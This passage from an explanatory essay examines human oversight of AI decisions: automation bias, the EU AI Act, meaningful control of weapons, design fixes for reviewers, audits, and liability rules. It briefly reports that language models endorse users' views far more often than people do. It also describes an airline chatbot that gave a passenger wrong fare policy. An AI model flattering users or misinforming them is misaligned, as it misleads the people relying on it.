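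Older systems may be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system for a sensitive use already on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if no one modifies them. A company that buys recruitment software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without these requirements applying.

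### Can the law make people aware of their own bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the second ability on the list makes Article 14 the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They doubt that it will do much good as written.

One problem with Article 14 of the EU AI Act is that it places the duty to address automation bias on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment, which also affect how much people defer to a machine. A provider can put a warning on every draft, but it cannot stop a hospital from requiring staff to sign forty drafts an hour. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it as requiring deployers to deal with the causes they control.

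Providers may also treat the duty as met once they add a paragraph to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a provider that never tests its warnings cannot know whether they work. But even awareness may not improve oversight. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had practised evaluating AI output critically and still did worse when it contained errors. A lighter workload might help more without raising awareness, but the wording of Article 14 does not clearly require it.

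A regulator would also find it hard to prove a breach, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore suggest treating automation bias itself as evidence that the provider or deployer failed. But a single mistake proves little. Suppose a careful doctor catches 60 per cent of a system's errors and a doctor who never looks at the scan catches none. The careful doctor still misses 40 per cent, so the other doctor is only two and a half times as likely to miss any particular error.

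Researchers usually show automation bias with experiments on many decisions, which would probably cost too much to repeat for each court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions, including when the reviewer made each decision. A log of two hundred signatures, each less than a minute after the last, would be much stronger evidence of automation bias than one missed clot.

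Sometimes it is not clear that the reviewer made a mistake. In one example, a provider promises that its recruitment system will select each group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system has missed its target. The reviewer may still think the selection is fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. If the reviewer lets the result stand, a court cannot easily tell whether she deferred to the system or disagreed with the target.

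The duty could also do harm. A provider that fears a fine for encouraging over-reliance has a reason to design a system whose advice people reject too often, because the consequences will fall on the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier think that lawmakers may have accepted some extra human error to keep machines from taking over decisions. That choice could do a lot of harm in medicine, where doctors already reject a lot of correct advice. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so that providers would have to keep up with the evidence on which measures help.

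Automation bias also undermines an exception in the Act. A provider can declare that a system for a sensitive use is not high-risk if, for example, it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that such a system can still sway the person it supports, and that the provider decides whether the exception applies before any regulator reviews it. Paul Weiss reports that the draft guidelines treat the exception as narrow. Providers that use it must document their reasoning and register the system, and the exception does not cover profiling.

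A hospital or bank that meets all its duties under the AI Act may still break the GDPR. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover how the provider and deployer arrange oversight, while the SCHUFA judgment on the GDPR concerns what determined the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that a decision can remain automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a well-trained reviewer who is fully aware of automation bias has the power to change it.

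### Meaningful control of weapons

The idea that human control should be "meaningful" became popular in the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack.

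Many governments and campaigners adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

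Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each action. A car that brakes by itself for pedestrians can satisfy tracking, because it does what its driver and designers have reason to want. The hospital's system fails tracking if it cannot take account of a swollen leg, which any doctor would see as a reason to suspect a clot. The hospital fails tracing if the developer understands the system's weaknesses and the doctor accepts responsibility for the diagnosis, but no one person does both.

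Even if a person approved the target, the targeting process behind the Minab strike also failed the tracking condition, because it did not respond to the fact that the site was a school.

The US Defense Department uses a different phrase in the 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. It calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching a weapon on and off. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Much of the human judgment can therefore happen before a weapon is used. The directive covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that only suggests targets to military staff.

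States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres called for one by 2026. A 2025 draft from the UN's expert group uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what each context requires. In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, and five, including the United States and Russia, opposed it.

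The United States and China have made narrower commitments. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Under such an agreement, a person with a few seconds to approve a target would still count as involved.

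### Would the doctor's review count?

| Rule | What the person must know | When they act | Power they need | What needs proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | All the relevant data | Before the decision takes effect | Authority and competence to change it | The organisation must be able to show that it complied |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | The input data and other relevant factors | While the decision is being made | Authority and competence to reject the recommendation | The organisation must be able to show that it complied |
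| *Tameside* duty | Enough to answer the right question, which may include how reliable the system is | Before deciding | The official's own legal power to decide | The challenger must show that no reasonable authority would have thought it knew enough |
| California | How to interpret the output, and other relevant information | Before the decision | Authority to make or change it | That the person's involvement met all three parts of the definition |
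| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | The system's limits, its output and automation bias | While the system is in use | Ability to override the output and stop the system | That the design and staffing made effective oversight possible |
| US Directive 3000.09 | How the weapon works and what it is doing | Before and during use | Judgement over the use of force, and the ability to switch the weapon off | Testing and senior review |

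The hospital would point to what the doctor could have done, while the patient would point out that the doctor signed within a minute. The EU guidelines and the British regulator's test both require the reviewer to really consider the data. If the hospital's records show that the doctor never opened the scan, her review would be hard to call meaningful, however much authority she had.

Under the AI Act, a regulator would look more at whether the provider and the hospital made proper review possible. If a doctor with plenty of time and training ignores the scan, that does not by itself show that either of them broke the rules. The case against the hospital is stronger if it gave her forty drafts an hour, because even a careful doctor could not have reviewed them all properly. A careless doctor's review can therefore fail the test of meaningful involvement even though the hospital has met its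 duties under the AI Act.

None of these legal texts sets a minimum time for a review. That may be sensible, since a simple chest infection takes less time to review than a rare disease, and a doctor could wait out a fixed minimum without reading anything. But without a minimum, the patient has to argue about time indirectly, by showing that nobody could have considered the relevant data in the minute available. Silva Urdaneta's test of control, which requires a real possibility of contradiction, addresses the problem more directly.

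Even if the patient wins this argument, many of the remedies come too late for her. The right to contest a decision helps someone who has been refused a loan, because the bank can reconsider, but it is much less useful to a patient who has already collapsed from a clot. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a large company that breached them could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but the money would go to the authorities. The patient would still need to claim compensation for her injury, for example in negligence or under the EU's rules on defective products.

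## Can human oversight be made to work?

The law can require a hospital to give its reviewer time and authority, but it cannot make her notice which of the AI's drafts are wrong. Some critics think people are so bad at noticing errors that requiring human oversight does more harm than good. A few of the methods researchers have tried for helping reviewers have worked in experiments, though these often take up the time that hospitals buy AI to save.

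### The case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed more than forty such policies and objected that people cannot provide the oversight required of them and that the policies make flawed systems look safe. An agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm, cite an official's review of its output as a safeguard, and let that official take the blame when the algorithm fails.

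Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that its reviewers could do their job, before it relied on human oversight. The public would then review that case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have had to defend Robodebt's income averaging before it sent out any demands.

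Green's first objection is a little too strong, because reviewers in the experiments with doctors did catch some of the machine's mistakes, though not reliably. His proposal also has a drawback, since officials working without an algorithm make mistakes too, and would keep making them while the agency gathered its evidence.

Human review can leave many wrong decisions uncorrected, as a case from Michigan shows. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found errors in 93 per cent of the fully automated fraud findings and 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped. After a lawsuit, the state promised to extend human involvement to every finding of fraud.

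*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) accuses companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use green labels. The paper argues that the phrase made sense for remotely supervised robots because sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back, and a supervisor could join that loop. A system that scores loan applications has no such return path. People also say "keep me in the loop" when they want information but don't expect to act on it, so a firm can describe someone who only receives the output as a "human in the loop".

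Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human reviewer has on decisions, and whether anyone has evidence of it. They do not estimate how many firms would fail this test. A firm with useful reviewers could also fail it because it has never measured their effect.

### What is the person there to do?

A reviewer who never improves a decision may still serve a purpose. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for involving a person. The last column of the table builds on their examples of what each role requires.

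| Role | What the person does | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, bias and results that don't suit the case | Power to change the result |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system in an emergency | Warning, practice and working controls |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Insight into how the system reached it |
| Dignitary | Treats the person affected as more than data | Time to listen |
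| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | Power, information, judgement and time |
| Stand-in | Shows that someone has responded to worries about automation | Little beyond being there |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Freedom from speed targets |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | Employment |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | Ability to translate between them and it |

A person who corrects errors needs the power to change decisions, but a person who only explains decisions to patients does not. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to say which role they intend. Supporters of the same law may have different goals. The Social Science Research Council reports that US bills requiring a human in the loop have continued to spread in 2026, and that unions value them as protection against job losses. Such a law could protect reviewers' jobs even if they caught no errors.

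Once lawmakers have chosen a role, Crootof and colleagues want them to regulate everything that affects how well a person can perform it. US railway rules already do this for systems that stop trains automatically. Designers must keep the operator engaged, give timely feedback about what the system is doing and why, and limit how much information the operator must process. Other rules require railway companies to record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. Under a similar rule, a hospital might have to record its assumption that its doctors catch 80 per cent of missed clots, and later check whether this is correct.

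This answers part of Green's case, because a reviewer can be worth having even if she corrects few errors. But it does not apply to the doctor who has forty drafts an hour to review, because she lacks the time to listen to patients or explain decisions, as well as the time to correct the drafts.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital could hide the AI's draft until the doctor has entered her own diagnosis. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. The hospital could instead ask the doctor why the AI's advice might be wrong.

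*AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that these designs reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance, also rates their effect as positive, but finds that several other measures made no difference or did harm. However, in an experiment with 373 participants on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs did not reduce the bias, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. The dermatologists who used CORA also committed to an answer first, but still abandoned some correct answers.

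According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. These designs are also slow. If an unaided diagnosis takes ten minutes, forty take almost seven hours, while signing forty drafts takes one hour. The hospital could instead hide a random tenth of the drafts. The doctor would then spend 40 minutes on four unaided diagnoses and 54 minutes signing the other 36 drafts, about an hour and a half in all.

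This would give her regular practice and give the hospital a record of what she thought before she saw the system's answer. The hospital could use that record to measure how often she corrects the system and how often it misleads her.

### Warnings and nudges

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with an AI's advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words in the AI's advice, and advice that only implied the answer. Each made people rely less on bad advice in at least some conditions, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

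General distrust can be dangerous too. Crootof and colleagues describe the captain of the USS *John S. McCain*, who had learned not to trust a glitchy new navigation system and so ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this switched off several safeguards. The crew lost track of which station was steering, and ten sailors died in a collision in 2017.

Reviewers might do better with a warning about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, tested such a warning. Qazi and colleagues, who also ran the Pakistani trial of flawed advice, randomly divided 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. They gave the doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other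 also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For comparison, flawed advice had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points in the earlier trial.

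This is good evidence that a cheap measure can help, but the lights may have worked by giving doctors a second opinion rather than by making them more watchful. The overall score also combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it does not show whether the doctors rejected more bad advice. The trial may also overstate how well the lights work, because the researchers chose the errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves. If all four models miss a faint clot, the doctor sees a wrong draft with a green light beside it and might check it less than she would with no light.

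### Do explanations help?

Regulators and developers often hope that a reviewer will catch more errors if the system explains its answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people trust right and wrong answers alike, while links to sources helped them accept the right answers and resist the wrong ones. But links can also mislead people, as they did some of the dermatologists.

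Five experiments with 731 participants in total, which *AI Watchdog* summarises, suggest that an explanation reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem. An arrow pointing to a suspected clot makes checking easier because the doctor can look at that spot. If she is given a fluent paragraph on why the symptoms fit pneumonia, she would have to work through the whole case to find out what it left out. Explanations are therefore least useful against omission errors.

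*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to check. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who did significantly worse with wrong advice than with no advice.

The format of an AI's explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, which is how doctors often present cases to each other. A hospital would need to test the explanations its AI gives, because a familiar format is not always safe.

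### Planted errors and smaller caseloads

A hospital could also insert known errors into the drafts, count how many each doctor catches, and remove the rest before they reach a patient. Researchers have used planted errors to measure automation bias, but there is little evidence on how well this method works as a routine safeguard.

In theory, planted errors give reviewers a reason to look. In the earlier example, when 1 per cent of drafts were wrong, checking a draft cost the doctor $10 and saved her only $3 in penalties on average. If the hospital planted errors in another 3 per cent and penalised her equally for missing those, a check would save her about $12, so she would do better to read the drafts. The hospital could also measure what share of errors she catches. Estimating a catch rate of 60 per cent to within 10 points would take about 90 planted errors, or about two weeks of signing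 at this rate.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to be convincing. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers, without telling the radiologists, changed 30 per cent of an AI's mammogram ratings by a single category, which was plausible enough to escape notice. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* warns that reviewers who know about a test may behave differently during it. Secret tests avoid that problem, but they are harder to run and staff may resent them.

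Limiting the caseload would address a complaint that Green repeated to the Financial Times in 2025, that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Direct evidence on caseload limits is also scarce. Pathologists given a ten-second countdown abandoned correct judgements no more often than without one, though their errors were larger. The online workers who did not know the rules for counting emissions would probably have missed the same mistakes even with an extra hour.

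Reviewing ten drafts an hour instead of forty would take four times as many hours. The extra time might still be worthwhile, because a doctor with 90 seconds per draft can't reach her own diagnosis first or follow up an explanation.

### A second reader

If one doctor catches 60 per cent of errors, a second who works independently should catch 60 per cent of those that remain, so together they would catch 84 per cent. But two doctors who trained in the same way and read the same draft will tend to miss the same errors. The second adds nothing when no doctor could detect the error, and each may also leave the checking to the other.

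Human reviewers are more useful when they form their judgements independently. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), it is well documented that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements gives better results than either alone. It is much less clear when people do better by looking at the AI's output and deciding for themselves.

A hospital could therefore have a doctor and an AI system diagnose each patient separately, and send only their disagreements to a second doctor. In the dermatology experiment, the doctors' first answers and CORA's would have conflicted on 219 to 263 of the 736 questions, leaving the second doctor to settle about a third. On up to 44 questions, both could have given the same wrong answer, and nobody would have looked again. The first doctor would also have to work without the draft, which takes away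 most of the saving.

### Measuring whether oversight works

Many of these measures can be tested only if people agree on what counts as success. In 2025 researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work on this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework, which defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this definition, a hospital could not call its oversight effective merely because a doctor had signed every draft.

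They distinguish three levels of success:

- **Handover:** a person takes over safely when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- **Error detection:** a person recognises bad output and decides whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** a person overrides bad output and leaves good output alone, ideally so that the two together do better than either could separately.

To reach any of these levels, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to act, and have an action available that would help. The framework helps locate a failure more precisely than a label such as "human error" does. The doctor who missed the clot had the scan on her screen but did not notice what was on it. The sub-postmasters never received the information that would have exposed Horizon's faults.

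Whether a reviewer does more good than harm can depend on how serious each mistake is. In the earlier example, a doctor who corrected six mistakes could wrongly overrule only about six correct drafts before she did more harm than good, assuming every mistake was equally harmful. If the six mistakes she corrected were missed clots, and a missed clot does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, she could order 60 unnecessary scans before the harm cancelled out the benefit.

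Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who watches what and who may intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each assume the other was responsible. These examples show that the template can help find gaps in a plan, but they do not yet show that organisations using it do less harm.

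### The people around the loop

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that a reviewer's ability to oversee a system depends on her relationships with other people. A doctor learns what to look for partly by arguing with colleagues. If an AI system gives her a confident answer, she may stop asking them. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

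Reviewers also need contact with the system's developers, who can fix faults that no reviewer could correct one case at a time. They need contact with the people affected as well, because a patient may be the only one who knows that she took a long flight.

Banks proposes a theory but does not test it. The theory suggests a simple check on all the measures above: asking whom a reviewer can call when she has doubts, and what happens when she calls.

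### Checking cases or checking the system

Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which can stop a single bad output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and can change or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer to enforce rules and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a report, while safety officers track the error rate and a committee restricts the AI to certain groups of patients. A clinical lead can suspend the AI for some conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

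Some failures are visible only across many decisions. A recruiter who reads one rejected application cannot see that the AI system rejects women more often than men. A doctor who is not catching a system's errors will not notice that they have become more common.

An audit can detect such a change with a fairly small sample. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 drafts a day, and an update raises the share with errors from 1 to 3 per cent. Each month, auditors diagnose 500 randomly chosen cases without seeing the drafts, then compare their diagnoses with the drafts. They would expect to find about 5 errors before the update and 15 after it. If the hospital investigated whenever they found 10 or more, it would catch the change about 93 per cent of the time, and would investigate needlessly in about 3 per cent of months when the error rate had not changed. This assumes that the auditors recognise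 every error. If they miss many, they will need a larger sample or a lower threshold.

But the update would add about 20 wrong drafts a day, so up to 600 could go out before the next audit. An audit also achieves little unless someone with the power to suspend the system is willing to do so. The argument for audits rests more on such reasoning, and on experience in other industries, than on trials with AI.

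### Where does case-by-case review work?

An analysis of more than a hundred experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse on decisions but better on creative tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. Case-by-case review should therefore help most on tasks where the reviewer is a better judge than the AI, and the number of such tasks is shrinking.

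Human oversight can also work when checking the work is much easier than doing it, as with spotting an invented citation or a wrong sum, provided the reviewer bothers to check. It can work too when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. In a trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors saw real patients with a chatbot's help. The researchers could not tell their notes from those of doctors without it, and concluded that the doctors had not simply copied its suggestions. The doctors may have ignored the chatbot, but they could also question and examine the patients.

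Appeals are also promising, because they send reviewers a higher proportion of wrong decisions. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 are wrongly refused. If five of them appeal, along with about 20 of the other 990, the reviewer gets about 25 cases, of which five are wrong. With one case in five wrong instead of one in 100, she has good reason to read each carefully. This works for a refused loan or benefit, if people know that they can appeal and find it easy. It would not have helped the patient with the clot, who had no reason to doubt her diagnosis until she collapsed.

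Routine approval gives mainly false assurance when the system is usually right, the reviewer sees only what the system saw, and she has no time to form her own view. All three conditions apply to the doctor who reviews forty drafts an hour. In an eight-hour day she can sign 320 drafts or, at ten minutes each, make 48 independent diagnoses. The monthly audit would therefore take one doctor between ten and eleven days. The hospital would have to give up about 3,300 routine approvals, and would miss any errors she would have caught in the 90 seconds she spends on each.

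## Can liability be placed on someone better able to prevent the harm?

A doctor who has 90 seconds to check each draft from an AI system can't prevent many of the system's mistakes, even if she fears a lawsuit. The hospital that sets her workload and the developer that tests the system could prevent more of them. Economists have long argued that the law should make such parties pay. Courts and lawmakers have begun to do this, but a patient who is compensated this way may still get no explanation.

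### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose doctors could halve the number of missed clots by spending $800,000 worth of extra time on scans, while the developer could do the same by retraining the system for $100,000. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, so it should be liable.

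*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed that judges decide only which party is best placed to apply the Learned Hand formula and act on the result, rather than apply the formula themselves. That party then pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, and decides which precautions are worthwhile.

The economist Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the theory behind this. If a firm spends *x* on care, an accident happens with probability *p*(*x*) and does harm *h*, society wants the lowest total of

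*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Strict liability makes the firm pay for both its precautions and the harm from accidents, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Fault-based liability can lead to the same level, because a firm that meets the court's standard of care avoids paying damages. But the court has to know what the right standard is and whether the firm met it. A firm that meets the standard also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit the use of its product. For example, a careful developer might sell its system to a hospital where the system works badly for the patients.

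Both rules weaken when victims often fail to get compensation. If only one injured patient in four gets it, the damages would have to be four times the harm to give the developer the same incentive as compensating every patient in full.

### When the firm cannot pay

A firm can't lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and so may take too little care.

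Suppose a faulty update to a diagnostic system would cause $10 million of harm, and the developer has only $3 million to lose. The last two columns of the table show what the developer expects to pay in total if courts treat the basic test as proper care.

| Testing | Chance of harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under fault-based liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
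| None | 10% | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Basic ($200,000) | 4% | $600,000 | $320,000 | $200,000 |
| Extensive ($500,000) | 3% | $800,000 | $590,000 | $500,000 |

The basic test is best for society, and a developer that could pay in full would run it under either rule. Under strict liability, the developer here, which can't pay in full, saves $20,000 by not testing at all. Under fault-based liability it runs the basic test, because doing so frees it from paying damages. Shavell shows that fault-based liability generally works better for firms that can't pay, provided courts can judge how careful they were.

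Insurance could cover the rest of the harm, but a firm with few assets has less reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that the person would otherwise not have to pay. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer can easily check whether a hospital has bought a second AI system to review drafts, but checking whether the doctors are paying attention is much harder.

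### When several parties must take care

If the developer paid for every accident, the hospital would have less reason to give its doctors time to be careful. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule in *Liability for robots II* to keep everyone careful. If only the operator was careless, the operator pays, and if only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If both took proper care, the manufacturer pays, even if its product had no defect.

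The manufacturer then has a reason to invest in safety, because it pays for the accidents that careful people can't prevent. In the model, doubling its spending on research halves these accidents. Suppose it expects to pay $4 million in damages if it spends $1 million on research, $2 million if it spends $2 million, and $1 million if it spends $4 million. Its total cost is lowest when it spends $2 million on research. That amount is also best for society, and no court has to decide how much research was enough.

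A manufacturer held liable can pass the cost on to operators by charging for each use, which discourages them from overusing the machine. Guerra and colleagues think operators would find it much harder to pass costs up to manufacturers, so they prefer to place liability on the manufacturer first. They acknowledge that operators will use the machines too much if the manufacturer can't charge for use, and that the threat of liability doesn't affect a manufacturer that has gone out of business.

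Some patients may receive no compensation under negligence law because the system is so accurate that checking each draft is not worthwhile. The rule would require the manufacturer to pay them.

But the manufacturer would also save money by proving that someone else was careless. Guerra and colleagues expect it to build record-keeping into its machines for that purpose. A log showing that the doctor signed within a minute could then move the cost from the developer to her. To avoid making her a moral crumple zone, a court would have to treat the hospital, which set her pace, as the operator.

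Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that making manufacturers compensate victims would give car owners too little reason to demand safer cars or travel less. Suppose two driverless cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If each manufacturer compensates the other car's owner and recovers the money through its charges, each owner still bears only $25,000 of the $50,000 total, the same as if there were no liability. Shavell would make manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead, so that each owner would bear their own loss directly and the other owner's through the manufacturer's charges.

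Guerra and colleagues object that victims would then have no reason to sue. Also, the problem Shavell describes arises only when both parties to an accident use the machines. A patient whose clot was missed has not injured anyone else, so ordinary strict liability would still give the developer a reason to improve its system.

### Three regimes for three kinds of failure

These models assume that a court can tell who did what. *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (Beckers and Teubner, 2023) also covers cases in which a court can't. It proposes three regimes, and a court would use each only if those above it in the table did not apply.

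| Regime | When it applies | What the victim must show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent liability | Someone delegates a task to software that makes its own decisions | The software breached a duty and caused the harm, in a way no programmer could foresee or explain | The user alone |
| Enterprise liability | People and software work so closely that nobody can separate their contributions | The joint decision was unlawful and caused the harm | Usually the producer first, which can recover shares from the others |
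| Fund liability | Many systems interact | Their combined decisions breached a duty and caused the harm | A fund financed by the industry |

Principal-agent liability treats the software much like an employee. In one of Beckers and Teubner's examples, a Hong Kong investor sued a broker after trading software lost more than $20 million in one day in 2018. They would hold the broker liable for the software's wrongful decisions even if the broker itself did nothing wrong, because it chose to delegate the work. It would pay only for losses from decisions that breached its duties to the client. Guerra and colleagues would make the manufacturer pay if the user had been careful. Beckers and Teubner think this confuses the risk of making software with the risk of delegating to it, and they leave manufacturing faults to product liability.

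The fund is for events such as the 2010 "flash crash" on US markets, when similar trading algorithms reinforced one another's decisions. Firms would pay into it according to their market share. It would compensate investors only if the algorithms had broken the law or market rules, since prices also fall for ordinary reasons. The regulator in charge could order firms to fix the cause, for example by slowing down automated trading.

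### The journalists and their software

Beckers and Teubner illustrate enterprise liability with an invented case based on the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies. Journalists use software to mark, sort and select the documents, and check what it finds. They then accuse an innocent person. The journalists and the software produced the false accusation together, but nobody can point to a wrongful act by either, because the software worked as intended and the journalists were careful.

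Fault-based liability fails here because no one was at fault, and principal-agent liability fails because the software did not decide to accuse anyone. Under enterprise liability, a court would attribute the accusation to the journalists and software together, much as it can attribute a decision to a company without asking which director persuaded the others. The victim could then sue the news organisation or the software's producer, whichever was at the centre of the partnership. That defendant would recover money from the others according to how much each controlled the work and gained from it.

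This addresses Licklider's blended decisions. The patient with the clot would not have to prove whether the draft changed the doctor's mind or only confirmed her view, or which of several neglected precautions would have prevented the injury. If the injury cost $100,000 and the hospital's share was 40 per cent, the developer could pay the patient in full and recover $40,000 from the hospital.

The patient would still have to prove that the joint decision was unlawful, which could be difficult if no competent doctor would have seen the clot. The defendants could also argue that their contributions were separable. If a log showed that the doctor never opened the scan, the case might fall outside this regime, leaving her with a claim against the doctor or the hospital.

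García-Micó, in a mostly favourable review of Beckers and Teubner's book, notes that the manufacturer will usually pay. That is sensible if the design caused the harm, but less so if the hospital's workload did. The shares are supposed to correct this, but Beckers and Teubner give no formula for weighing control against benefit. The developer and the hospital could therefore still dispute who did what, although the patient would already have her money. The doctor might owe a share too, since the regime covers the people in the partnership as well as the companies.

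Enterprise liability could also discourage useful work. Some countries' defamation laws protect careful reporting in the public interest even when it turns out to be wrong, and enterprise liability could remove that protection from journalists who use software. García-Micó doubts that countries would cooperate enough to create a worldwide fund. The book's more realistic suggestion is a European standard that other countries might copy.

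### Could the AI system itself be liable?

Some scholars propose making AI systems legal persons, as companies are. An AI system could then own money and carry insurance, and victims could sue it without having to find out who was responsible for it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but by 2020 Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

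The main objection is that the system could shield the people behind it from liability. If its owner gave it $1 million and it caused $10 million of harm, victims could recover only $1 million. Lawmakers would be deliberately creating the kind of defendant Shavell warned about. They could require the system to hold more money or insurance, but they could just as well require this of the owner. Software also has no personal wealth or freedom to protect, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it more careful.

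Beckers and Teubner make a narrower proposal, in which software would count as a person only to the extent needed to make its user liable for its mistakes.

### What courts have done without new laws

Air Canada tried a version of this defence in a dispute with a passenger, Jake Moffatt, who had asked its chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website said they could not, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800.

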